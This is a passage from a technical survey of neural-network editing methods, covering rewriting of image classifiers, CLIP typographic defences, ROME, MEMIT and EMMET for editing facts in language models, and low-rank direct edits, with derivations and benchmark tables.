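Fine-tuning was less reliable. With the teapot as the training example, single-layer fine-tuning corrected three of the six predictions, and the network still classified the other three objects as iPods. Later-layer fine-tuning corrected five, but the network then classified the vase as a teapot, because it had partly learned to associate the written word in the training example with the label "teapot". Later-layer fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs of iPods, while rewriting left it almost unchanged.

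This is the cleanest result in the paper, but the test was very narrow. The teapot photograph was one of the six test pictures, so only five were left to test generalization when it served as the exemplar. Every label read "iPod". An edit that neutralizes that word might not work on a label that reads "pizza", and a user cannot prepare a pair of images for every possible word.

Later defences deal with writing in general, a much broader problem than the one the 2021 "iPod" edit addressed. *Dyslexify* (2025) works on versions of CLIP built as Vision Transformers. It finds the attention heads (small units that carry information between patches) that pass on information about text, and switches off their contribution to the vector that summarises the image. In all the model sizes it examined, this information appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time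 Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that the search for these heads becomes noisier in deeper models, and offers a way to find them without labelled examples.

### A larger test with synthetic changes

Collecting photographs by hand limited both tests to a few objects, so Santurkar and colleagues built a program that generates test cases from existing image collections. A segmentation model finds every pixel that belongs to a concept such as "road", "grass" or "wheel", and a style-transfer program repaints those pixels with a new texture, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The researchers used two segmentation models, which recognise 182 and 1,230 concepts, and eight styles: snow, gravel, wood, graffiti, fur, flowers, autumn colours, and black and white.

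To ensure that each case had a substantial error to fix, they kept only those where the concept appeared in at least 20% of the test images of three or more categories and repainting it lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%. They also removed by hand any cases where the concept was essential to the category. For example, nobody can reasonably expect a classifier to tell a terrier from a poodle after a program repaints every dog.

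For each combination of concept and style, the researchers picked one category at random and took three or ten exemplars from it. They used 30% of the remaining repainted images, from all categories, for validation and 70% for testing. Each style had three source images. The researchers used one, such as an image of a particular piece of wood, to texture the exemplars, and the other two to test whether the edit also worked for new textures.

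The networks were a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places-365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The score was the share of errors corrected, so an edit that reduced the number of misclassified repainted images from 200 to 150 would score 25%. To protect ordinary behaviour, the researchers rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on the unaltered test images by more than 0.25%, which allows a net loss of about 125 correct predictions on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. If every setting broke the limit, they left the network unedited.

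Rewriting and fine-tuning both worked fairly well on the category that supplied the exemplars, including when the textures were new. For concepts from the smaller segmentation model, the best plotted scores are roughly 75% for VGG16 and 60% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 55 to 65% for the two Places networks.

In the other categories, rewriting often removed more than 20% of the errors, even with three exemplars, whereas fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it corrected. With the same texture, rewriting removed at best roughly 25% of these errors for VGG16 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 35 to 40% for the Places networks. With new textures, its best results were lower, between about 12 and 20%. Giving fine-tuning more exemplars, or allowing it to lose more accuracy, often made its results in these categories worse.

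In one case, the researchers used pictures of English springer spaniels, with the grass repainted as snow, as exemplars for a VGG16 classifier. Among the test images they sorted by outcome, rewriting corrected 32.89% and introduced new errors in 7.24%, while fine-tuning corrected 3.12% and introduced new errors in 11.25%. In one of the new errors from rewriting, the classifier mistook a unicycle for a mountain bike.

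The results also varied widely between concepts: with ten exemplars, the averages for single concepts ranged from about −60% to more than 40% across rewriting and single-layer fine-tuning. A good average is therefore little guarantee that the next edit will work, and even in the best cases most errors in other categories remained. Rewriting changed something that categories share, which fine-tuning on the same pictures failed to do, but the network was still far from treating a wooden wheel as a wheel everywhere.

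The same style-transfer program made all the repainted images, and a network may react partly to artefacts that the program leaves behind. An edit that cancels this reaction would score well without improving the network's response to real wood or gravel. Testing on new textures does not rule this out, since those images went through the same program, but the snow photographs help because they are real.

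### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the synthetic test with parts of the method changed or removed. The most surprising result was that matching the layer's outputs over the whole image worked better than matching them only inside a mask covering the concept, as Bau and colleagues had done. Both practical edits, for snow and for "iPod", used the version without a mask.

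The researchers suggest that the extra locations, where nothing needs correcting, act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its few examples too closely. At a location in the sky above the car, for example, the key k is almost the same in x and x′, and the target value is what the original layer returns for k, so the error is close to zero without an edit. An edit adds Λ(C⁻¹u)ᵀk before the nonlinear steps, so the error grows if Λ is large and the key of the sky overlaps with the direction of the update. Including the sky in the sum therefore pushes the search towards a Λ that corrects the wheel and disturbs the sky as little as possible.

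C serves a similar purpose, but it shapes the direction of the update using keys from the whole collection, while the extra locations influence Λ using keys from the exemplar itself. Because the layer is nonlinear, C alone does not guarantee that the layer's final outputs stay the same, so the additional constraint may help.

The explanation is plausible, but other causes could contribute, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. In the last layers of a convolutional network, the features at one location depend on a large part of the image. Snow on the road therefore also changes the keys of the van and the buildings behind it, and matching the whole image corrects those keys too. The formula also uses the set S to compute u, so dropping the mask may change the direction of the edit as well as the search for Λ.

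Another variant removed the rank-one restriction and let gradient descent change all the layer's weights to match the same values. These edits corrected far fewer errors, both in the category that supplied the exemplars and in other categories. The researchers conclude that the restriction keeps the network from overfitting to a few images.

This comparison is more informative than the one with fine-tuning, because rewriting and fine-tuning differ in both their objective (matching features or predicting a label) and how freely they can change the weights. Here the target features were the same in both versions, so the gap must come from the form of the update. But lifting the restriction also discards the direction C⁻¹u. The result therefore shows that an unrestricted update is worse, but not whether a rank-one update in some other direction would have done just as well. Brown and colleagues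 took up that question in 2023.

On VGG16, with snow and graffiti as the styles, rewriting deeper layers corrected more errors, both in the exemplars' category and in others. Single-layer fine-tuning also improved with depth in the exemplars' category and worked best at the second-to-last convolutional layer, but its results in the other categories got worse with depth. Deep edits probably work better because early layers respond to edges and colours, which many objects share, while deeper layers respond to something closer to a whole snowy road.

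More exemplars generally helped rewriting in all categories. They helped fine-tuning only in the category they came from, and less consistently.

### The data and knowledge behind an edit

The claim that an edit needs one or three exemplars leaves out the data used to choose its settings. In the synthetic test, the researchers tried several layers, with five combinations of learning rate and number of steps for each. They picked the best combination separately for every concept and style, using the validation images. Those images were labeled, showed the same repainted concept, and included the categories to which the edit was supposed to generalize. A user with only three exemplars could not have chosen the settings this way.

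Fine-tuning had the same advantage and still failed in other categories, so the comparison between the methods still holds. The scores, however, are probably somewhat better than such a user could expect. The practical tests were closer to real use because Santurkar and colleagues used fixed settings that had done well in the synthetic study, namely the last convolutional layer and 20,000 steps for both networks. Those settings worked for snow and for CLIP, which suggests that users can sometimes reuse settings from one problem on another.

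The methods also used different information. Rewriting used both images of each pair, while fine-tuning used only the altered image and its label. Fine-tuning could have included the original images, or ordinary pictures from many categories, to make the model less likely to favour one label. The experiments therefore show that rewriting beats a simple form of fine-tuning on very few examples from one category, but they do not compare it with the best training procedure possible for the same effort.

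The edits and the evaluation also share data, because the researchers computed C from the keys of the entire test set and measured lost accuracy on that same set. The effect is probably minor, since the calculation used no labels and a few exemplars contribute little among so many images. Still, C protects the directions that those images use, so a separate set of images would have given a stricter measure of locality.

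Brown and colleagues later reused the snow pictures and the synthetic cases to study how edited networks perform on corrupted images. However, they drew the synthetic exemplars from many categories, which made that task easier.

Besides data, the method requires the user to know what causes the errors. In the snow example, someone has to realise that snow on the road is the cause, mark the road, and produce a convincing copy with snow. The pipeline that created the synthetic tests can help find the cause by repainting one concept at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls in each category. Santurkar and colleagues found that repainting grass lowered VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% and made no difference to its accuracy on collies. They also found that the category "groom" depended on the presence of a dress.

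Such rules differ between networks, even when their overall accuracy is similar. Repainting trees reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but a VGG16's by less than 5%, so an edit for sloths without trees would be worthwhile in the ResNet-50 but of little use in the VGG16. Checking one style across all concepts and categories took less than eight hours on a single GPU. However, the search can find only concepts that a segmentation model recognises, and it shows only that a change hurts accuracy. The user must still decide whether the dependence is a mistake, as when a network relies on grass to recognise a croquet ball, or reasonable, as it may be when a network relies on a dog's coat to identify its breed.

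That freedom to choose the pair also makes misuse possible. An attacker with access to the weights could map one pattern onto another to make the network fail, and Santurkar and colleagues mention the danger of edits that change the network's behaviour towards a particular group of people. For users trying to repair a network, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) removes the need to pinpoint the feature responsible for an error. It corrects the classifier using one corrupted image and its cleaned copy.

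## Rank-one and batch edits of facts in language models (2022)

Meng and colleagues first had to work out where in a language model to intervene, because nobody can see and mark a stored fact the way an editor marks snow in a photograph. They treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model completes it with the object. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes the model give a different object, such as Rome. It uses the same update that Bau and colleagues derived for generators, but obtains the key and value in a new way.

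### Tracing a fact through the model

To choose a layer, the researchers developed causal tracing, which runs one prompt through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they record the hidden state at every token and layer, along with the probability of the correct object.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability falls.
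3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and they measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the states that matter for the fact.

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state helped at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

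A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers added, so this result alone does not show which part of the model supplied the fact. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention parts separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored a hidden state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. The feed-forward parts in between evidently add something that the prediction depends on.

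Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties associated with it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for their edits. The tracing results are averages, but some facts behave differently. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Ten layers had to be restored together, which also suggests that a fact is spread over a range of layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) took up the separate question of whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

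### Finding the key

ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix as a linear associative memory. In GPT-2 XL, its keys have 6,400 entries. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli point out in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) that the keys' second-moment matrix C is therefore invertible only if the sample contains at least 6,400 linearly independent keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia tokens, including ordinary words as well as names.

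They read the key at the last token of the subject. GPT models process text from left to right, so this is the first position at which the whole name is available, and nothing after it can affect the key. The words before it can. The researchers therefore had the model generate short random texts, put each one in front of the subject, and averaged the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s),

where s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N prefixes, and k(·) is the vector that enters the second matrix at the subject's last token. Their implementation used 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Leaving them out lowered the combined score on their main benchmark from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding more or longer ones made almost no difference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same procedure to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and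 still reads the key at the subject's last token.

### Finding the value and inserting the fact

When Santurkar and colleagues edited classifiers, they took the value from the unaltered photograph. A false fact has no equivalent input. The features of a real Roman landmark might lead the model to answer "Rome", but they would also include the landmark's age, its builders and everything else the model associates with it.

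ROME therefore searches for a value. It places a trial vector z at the output of the feed-forward part, at the subject's last token, and adjusts z by gradient descent while all the weights stay fixed. The search minimises a sum of two terms:

- −log P(o* | xⱼ + p), averaged over the prefixes, where o* is the new object and p the prompt. This term is small when the model, with z in place, predicts "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in".
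- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions with and without z after the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a". This term is small when the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

The second term matters because the key identifies only the subject. The model has not yet processed "is located in" when it computes the key, so the same value has to work for every question about the tower, including those about its height. The term does not fully protect other facts about the subject. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

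Once k* and v* are known, the fact can be inserted using the exact formula for Λ, without the second search that the generator's convolutional layers required. The formula applies because the second matrix adds its output to the hidden state without another nonlinear step. An edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model placed the tower opposite St. Peter's Basilica and called it a symbol of Rome. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33, where tracing had shown that attention mattered. The fine-tuned model learned only the training sentence. It answered "Rome" when the prompt matched that sentence, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France.

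### Results on single facts

The first test used 10,000 records from zsRE, a collection of factual questions. Each record has one fact to insert, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of single-layer fine-tuning, one unconstrained and one that kept every weight within a small distance of its original value. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases, and in 88.1% when the prompt was paraphrased. Unconstrained fine-tuning scored 99.6% and 82.1%, and constrained fine-tuning scored 92.3% and 47.2%. MEND, an auxiliary network that learns to convert gradients into edits, was trained on zsRE itself and had the best result on paraphrases, 99.3%.

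The facts in zsRE are true, so an edit may only raise the probability of an answer that was already likely under the model. The researchers built a harder test, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability. Each record includes two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, a neighbourhood prompt might be about the Louvre.

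The three scores compare only two probabilities. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one for the edited prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same share for paraphrases. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the old object, still correct there, remains more probable than the new one. The combined score is their harmonic mean. The 2022 results cover 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights:

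| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Unconstrained fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Unconstrained fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
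| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new fact and its paraphrases but also spread the new object to nearly 90% of the neighbours. Constraining the fine-tuning prevented most of that damage but halved the paraphrase score. Only ROME did well on all three scores, and it did so in both models.

This result is strong evidence for ROME as a whole but weaker evidence for its central formula, because the comparison does not isolate C. ROME edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, while the two fine-tuning methods edited layers 1 and 0, which had done best in a search on 50 records. ROME's search for a value also used random prefixes and a term that protects the subject's other properties, whereas fine-tuning trained on the statement alone. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

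The researchers also edited GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token position they could target. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing had found that the feed-forward parts had the largest effects. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, damaged other facts, or both.

Fifteen volunteers compared texts written after 50 edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as the one from constrained fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency, which detects repetition, had not shown this loss.

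### Side effects that the benchmark missed

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, which does not itself mention the edited subject. For example, a question about Montesquieu's native language followed a sentence saying that Danielle Darrieux's was English. This lowered the neighbourhood score of GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit from 76% to 14%. The drop for an unedited model was much smaller, from 78% to 52%. Constrained fine-tuning scored lower than ROME on the ordinary prompts but higher with the added statement, at 38%.

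In a smaller model that ROME had edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The researchers call such edits "loud facts". The update is designed to limit changes for other keys, but these prompts contain the edited key itself. The layer returns the new value at "Louvre", as intended, and attention can then carry it to an unrelated question later in the text. The search for v* rewards a high probability of "Rome" and has no term that penalises this side effect.

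The edits also work in only one direction. A prompt for a famous landmark in Rome does not contain "Eiffel Tower", so it does not produce the edited key, and the model's answer stays the same. Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions takes two edits. They present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts rather than as a practical way to update them.

### From one fact to a batch

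Bringing a model up to date can mean changing thousands of facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to make these changes together. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over the old and new key-value pairs.

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, K₁ and V₁ the new ones, and let C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. The original weights satisfy W₀C₀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. The new weights W₀ + Δ must satisfy the normal equation for both sets:

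(W₀ + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ.

With R = V₁ − W₀K₁, the gaps between the values the editor wants and those the layer returns now, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

No list of the old keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimated the average of kkᵀ from Wikipedia text and multiplied it by a factor λ, typically 15,000. A sum over n keys is n times their average, so λ is in effect the number of old keys weighed against the new ones. Raising λ protects existing behaviour but weakens the edits. In their tests on GPT-J, the combined score peaked at a λ of about 10,000.

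### A smaller step in the same direction

For a single new fact, MEMIT changes the weights in the same direction as the rewriting update. Write r for v* − W₀k* and a for the number k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. Then

k*ᵀC₀⁻¹(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ) = k*ᵀ + ak*ᵀ = (1 + a)k*ᵀ.

Multiplying by the inverse of the bracket and dividing by 1 + a shows that k*ᵀ(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ equals k*ᵀC₀⁻¹/(1 + a). The MEMIT update is therefore

Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + a).

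The rewriting update is the same expression with a in the denominator instead of 1 + a, so rewriting moves the output for k* all the way to its target, while MEMIT moves it a fraction a/(1 + a) of the way.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, k*ᵀC⁻¹k* was 10/9. With C₀ = C, the fraction is (10/9)/(19/9) = 10/19, or about 53%. Rewriting moved the output from (1, 1) to (1, 3), but MEMIT moves it only to about (1, 2.05). The damage to the ordinary keys is proportional to the square of the step, so it falls from 3.6 to about 1.0.

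The step is longer for rare keys, which have a large a, and shorter when λ is large. The average of a over ordinary keys is the number of entries in a key divided by λ. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so with a λ of 15,000 the average is about 1.1, and a key with that a would move only about halfway. Subject names are rarer than most tokens, so their steps are probably longer.

In practice, the difference hardly shows. Gupta and colleagues applied a corrected version of ROME and a one-layer version of MEMIT to 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time. The combined scores were 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. They then derived a batch update, EMMET, that meets every new pair exactly:

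Δ = R(K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹.

EMMET applies the linear solution for several keys, from the work on generators, to facts. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less harm to the model's other abilities, but EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 facts and lowered scores on four general language tasks by similar amounts. They suggest that exactness gains little because k* is an average over prefixes, so the key in any real sentence will differ from it.

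### Spreading the edit over several layers

MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a vector that produces the new object when it replaces the hidden state at layer 8, again at the last subject token. The six layers must together make up the gap between this vector and the current hidden state. MEMIT edits layer 3 with a target of one-sixth of the gap, then runs the model again and measures the gap that remains. The target for layer 4 is one-fifth of that remainder, for layer 5 a quarter of what is then left, and so on until layer 8, where the target is the whole remaining gap.

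If every layer met its target exactly, each would supply one sixth of the change. The least-squares update usually falls short, so repeating the measurement passes part of the shortfall on to later layers. It also means that each layer's keys reflect the edits to earlier layers.

Spreading edits over several layers matters mainly for large batches. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it still worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but only 256 in Llama-2 7B. Beyond those sizes, editing several layers improved the results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

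### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues tested batches of up to 10,000 CounterFact facts on GPT-J, after removing requests that contradicted each other. ROME had to insert the facts one after another. The fine-tuning baseline trained one layer, with a penalty on large weights.

| 10,000 edits to GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
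| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| ROME, in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME's scores of about 50% mean that its edits did no better than chance at making the new object more probable than the old one. It had worked well for ten edits and began to deteriorate at 32. Fine-tuning's fluency score fell from 622 to 294, which indicates highly repetitive text, although its scores in the table are tolerable. MEMIT's fluency barely changed, at 620. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT's combined score was 82.0.

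The results on 10,000 true facts from zsRE were similar. MEMIT gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases and for 89.7% of paraphrases, compared with 69.6% and 64.8% for fine-tuning. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours for a batch of this size, while fine-tuning took about half an hour.

At this scale, MEMIT's edit is no longer low-rank. Each fact adds at most one to the rank of the change in each layer, but the edited matrices in GPT-J have only 4,096 rows, so 10,000 facts can produce a full-rank update. MEMIT still kept the correct answer ahead for most of the neighbours, while fine-tuning, which also had no limit on rank, failed to do so for more than half. Low rank therefore cannot explain why MEMIT preserved so many correct answers. The protection from C₀ is the obvious candidate, although MEMIT also differed from fine-tuning in which layers it edited and how it chose its targets.

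Smaller demonstrations used real information. Within days of the November 2022 US elections, the researchers inserted the results into the model, which then gave the new answer to every prompt used for editing and to 94% of paraphrases. For 289 stars, MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming each star's constellation from 53% to 86%.

These results are from 2022, on models far weaker than those in use now, but the methods are still standard points of comparison. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) runs MEMIT with λ = 15,000, and *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) tests ROME and MEMIT alongside two later editors.

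### Several facts about one subject

The facts in a CounterFact batch mostly concern different subjects. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested batches in which every fact concerns the same subject, as when an editor updates a person's job, nationality and employer together. Because the key depends on the name and the words before it, "John Smith now plays" and "John Smith comes from" produce the same key but require different values. A matrix can return only one value for a key, so least squares produces a compromise between them.

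MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply when a batch contained two facts about the same subject, and fell below 50% with ten. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, the success rate was 30% for 100 facts about John Smith, whereas edits of 100 matching facts about different people all succeeded. Accuracy on unrelated facts was perfect in the John Smith batch, but only because the edits had changed so little.

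Dong and colleagues fixed much of this by searching for a single value that satisfies all the facts about a subject, which raised success in the same test to 55%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, since they changed only how MEMIT chooses its values. It also shows that one value can hold several new facts about a subject, but not an unlimited number.

### Why an image has no subject token

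The user types the subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", and the program finds those tokens in the sentence. The last of them is the natural place to read the key. An image has no token for snow, and a snowy road has keys at many locations, some of which also contain a wheel or a kerb. An edit can match one of these keys exactly and still have little effect on the rest of the road if the other keys are very different.

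In a GPT model, later words cannot affect the key for "Eiffel Tower", so the key stays the same whatever question follows. Features in an image, however, depend on their surroundings on every side, and no location comes last or is certain to summarise the whole pattern.

Averaging a key over contexts is also harder for images than for text. ROME makes its key less dependent on context by putting 20 machine-written prefixes in front of the name, which takes almost no effort. To do the same for snow, someone has to collect or synthesise pictures with the same pattern in many scenes and find the snow in each. Causal tracing similarly requires the researcher to know which parts of the input to corrupt.

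## Direct low-rank edits and the test of the associative-memory explanation (2023)

Rewriting makes a low-rank change to the weights, in a direction taken from C. The experiments on generators and classifiers did not separate the effects of these two features. Santurkar and colleagues also tried unrestricted edits, but these dropped both features at once.

Brown and colleagues asked how much of rewriting's success comes from the low rank alone. They kept the low-rank restriction, dropped C, and let gradient descent choose the direction. If such an edit works as well as rewriting, the associative memory may just be an elegant way to derive a low-rank edit, which may work for the simpler reason that a network with few adjustable numbers cannot overfit a few images. If it works clearly worse, C or the way rewriting uses it probably matters.

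### Learning both factors

Direct low-rank editing freezes the whole network and adds a product UVᵀ to the weights W of one layer. The user sets the rank r in advance. If W has m rows and n columns, U has m rows and r columns, and V has n rows and r columns. For a key k the edited layer computes

(W + UVᵀ)k = Wk + U(Vᵀk).

Each column of V measures how strongly one pattern is present in the key, and the layer then adds the matching column of U to its output. Both factors start from chosen or random values, and gradient descent adjusts them together.

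Training matches features on exemplars, so it requires neither class labels nor the second-moment matrix. After training, the user can add UVᵀ to W and store the sum, so the edited network is no larger or slower than the original.

In a convolutional layer, the update is a 1 × 1 convolution. It applies the same matrix UVᵀ to the features at each location, independently of neighbouring locations. Adding it to one of VGG16's 3 × 3 layers changes only the central weight of each filter.

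The methods differ greatly in how many numbers they train. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the size of one of VGG16's fully connected layers, the counts are:

| Method, applied to a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Trained numbers |
|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 16,777,216 |
| Direct edit of rank one | 8,192 |
| Rewriting at rank one | 4,096 |

Rewriting trains only the column vector Λ, because C and the chosen key fix the row vector. This is the fewest trained parameters of any of these methods, but the count is a little misleading because the editor also estimates C from ordinary inputs. C has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a layer of this size, and it gives rewriting more information than the other methods have about what the edit should leave unchanged.

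In convolutional layers, by contrast, rewriting can train more numbers than a direct rank-one edit. The last convolution of VGG16 has 512 input channels and 512 output channels, so a direct rank-one edit trains 1,024 numbers. If rewriting treats the layer as Bau and colleagues treated the generator's, it trains a Λ with 512 entries for each of nine output locations, or 4,608 numbers. Rewriting can therefore spread its correction over a 3 × 3 area, but the direct edit cannot. The methods thus differ in more than C, which complicates any comparison on VGG16.

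### What gradient descent does with the direction

The simplest case shows what an editor gives up by dropping C. Take a linear layer, one key k* with a target value v*, and an update of rank one, so that U and V are single column vectors. Write e for the error that remains, v* − (W₀ + UVᵀ)k*. The gradients of the loss ‖e‖² are

```
with respect to U:   −2 (Vᵀk*) e
with respect to V:   −2 (Uᵀe) k*
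```

The bracket in each line is a single number. Every step therefore moves V by some multiple of k*, and after any number of steps

V = V₀ + ck*,

where V₀ is the starting value and c is a number that depends on the course of training. The best direction, C⁻¹k*, plays no part in this. The loss contains no information about other keys, so nothing in it can steer V towards that direction. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, training adjusts V along one direction and leaves it at its starting value along the other 4,095.

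If V₀ is zero, V ends up parallel to k*, and the result is the same plain update that single-layer fine-tuning produces from one pair. Limiting the rank therefore makes no difference for a single key.

A random V₀ causes additional unwanted changes to the layer's output for other keys. The part of V₀ orthogonal to k* has no effect on the output for k*, so the loss never corrects it. But that part overlaps with other keys, so the edit adds some multiple of U to the output for each of them.

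The two-dimensional example from the generators can put numbers on this. There, W₀ is the identity matrix, the ordinary keys are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the edit should change the output for k* = (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Start U at (0, 1) and train with small steps. The outcome depends on where V starts:

| Starting V | Final V | Output for (3, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
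| (0.35, −0.35) | (1.06, 0.35) | (3, 4.5) | (0, 1.5) | 20.5 |
| (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | 10 |
| (−0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 1.06) | (3, 1.5) | (0, 2.5) | 4.5 |
| Rewriting, with C | parallel to (1, 9) | (3, 0.6) | (0, 2.8) | 3.6 |

All four edits return (1, 3) for k*, so they have the same training loss. The edit from one random start does twice as much damage as the plain update, while the edit from the mirror image of that start comes close to the optimum by chance.

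Brown and colleagues used about ten random restarts for their direct edits. Restarts help if the user also checks each result on ordinary images and keeps the least harmful one. In the example, that check would pick the third row over the first. The check recovers, by trial and error, a little of the information that C supplies directly, but ten tries are too few to search thousands of directions.

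Other remedies help only partly. A very small V₀ shrinks the leak, as does weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, but both lead towards the plain update rather than C⁻¹k*. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can move V off the line V₀ + ck*, but they use no more information about the ordinary keys than plain gradient descent does.

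### Other locations as a stand-in for C

An exemplar contains more than one key, and this changes the argument considerably. Suppose that k* is the key at a snowy patch of road and that all the other locations in the picture look the same in both images. At those locations the edited layer should go on returning what it returned before. Write C_e for the sum of kkᵀ over them, r for the gap v* − W₀k*, and hold the targets fixed. For a linear layer the loss is then

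‖r − U(Vᵀk*)‖² + ‖U‖²(VᵀC_eV).

The new term penalises any response to the keys that should stay put. For a given V, choosing the best U leaves a loss of

‖r‖² / (1 + (Vᵀk*)² / (VᵀC_eV)),

and the V that makes this smallest is parallel to C_e⁻¹k*, provided that C_e has an inverse. This is the direction rewriting uses, with the other locations of the exemplar in place of a large sample of ordinary inputs. A direct edit trained on whole images can therefore learn its own version of the protection. It also stops short of the target by the same fraction as MEMIT does for a single fact, and for the same reason, since both weigh the new pair against the old ones.

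How well this works depends on which keys the exemplar contains. If it contains both ordinary keys of the example, (3, 0) and (0, 1), C_e equals C and the direct edit finds the direction (1, 9). If it contains only (0, 1), the edit can bring the loss to zero with a V along the first axis. The output for (3, 0), which is not in the exemplar, then becomes (3, 6). The damage is 36, ten times that of rewriting and more than three times that of the plain update.

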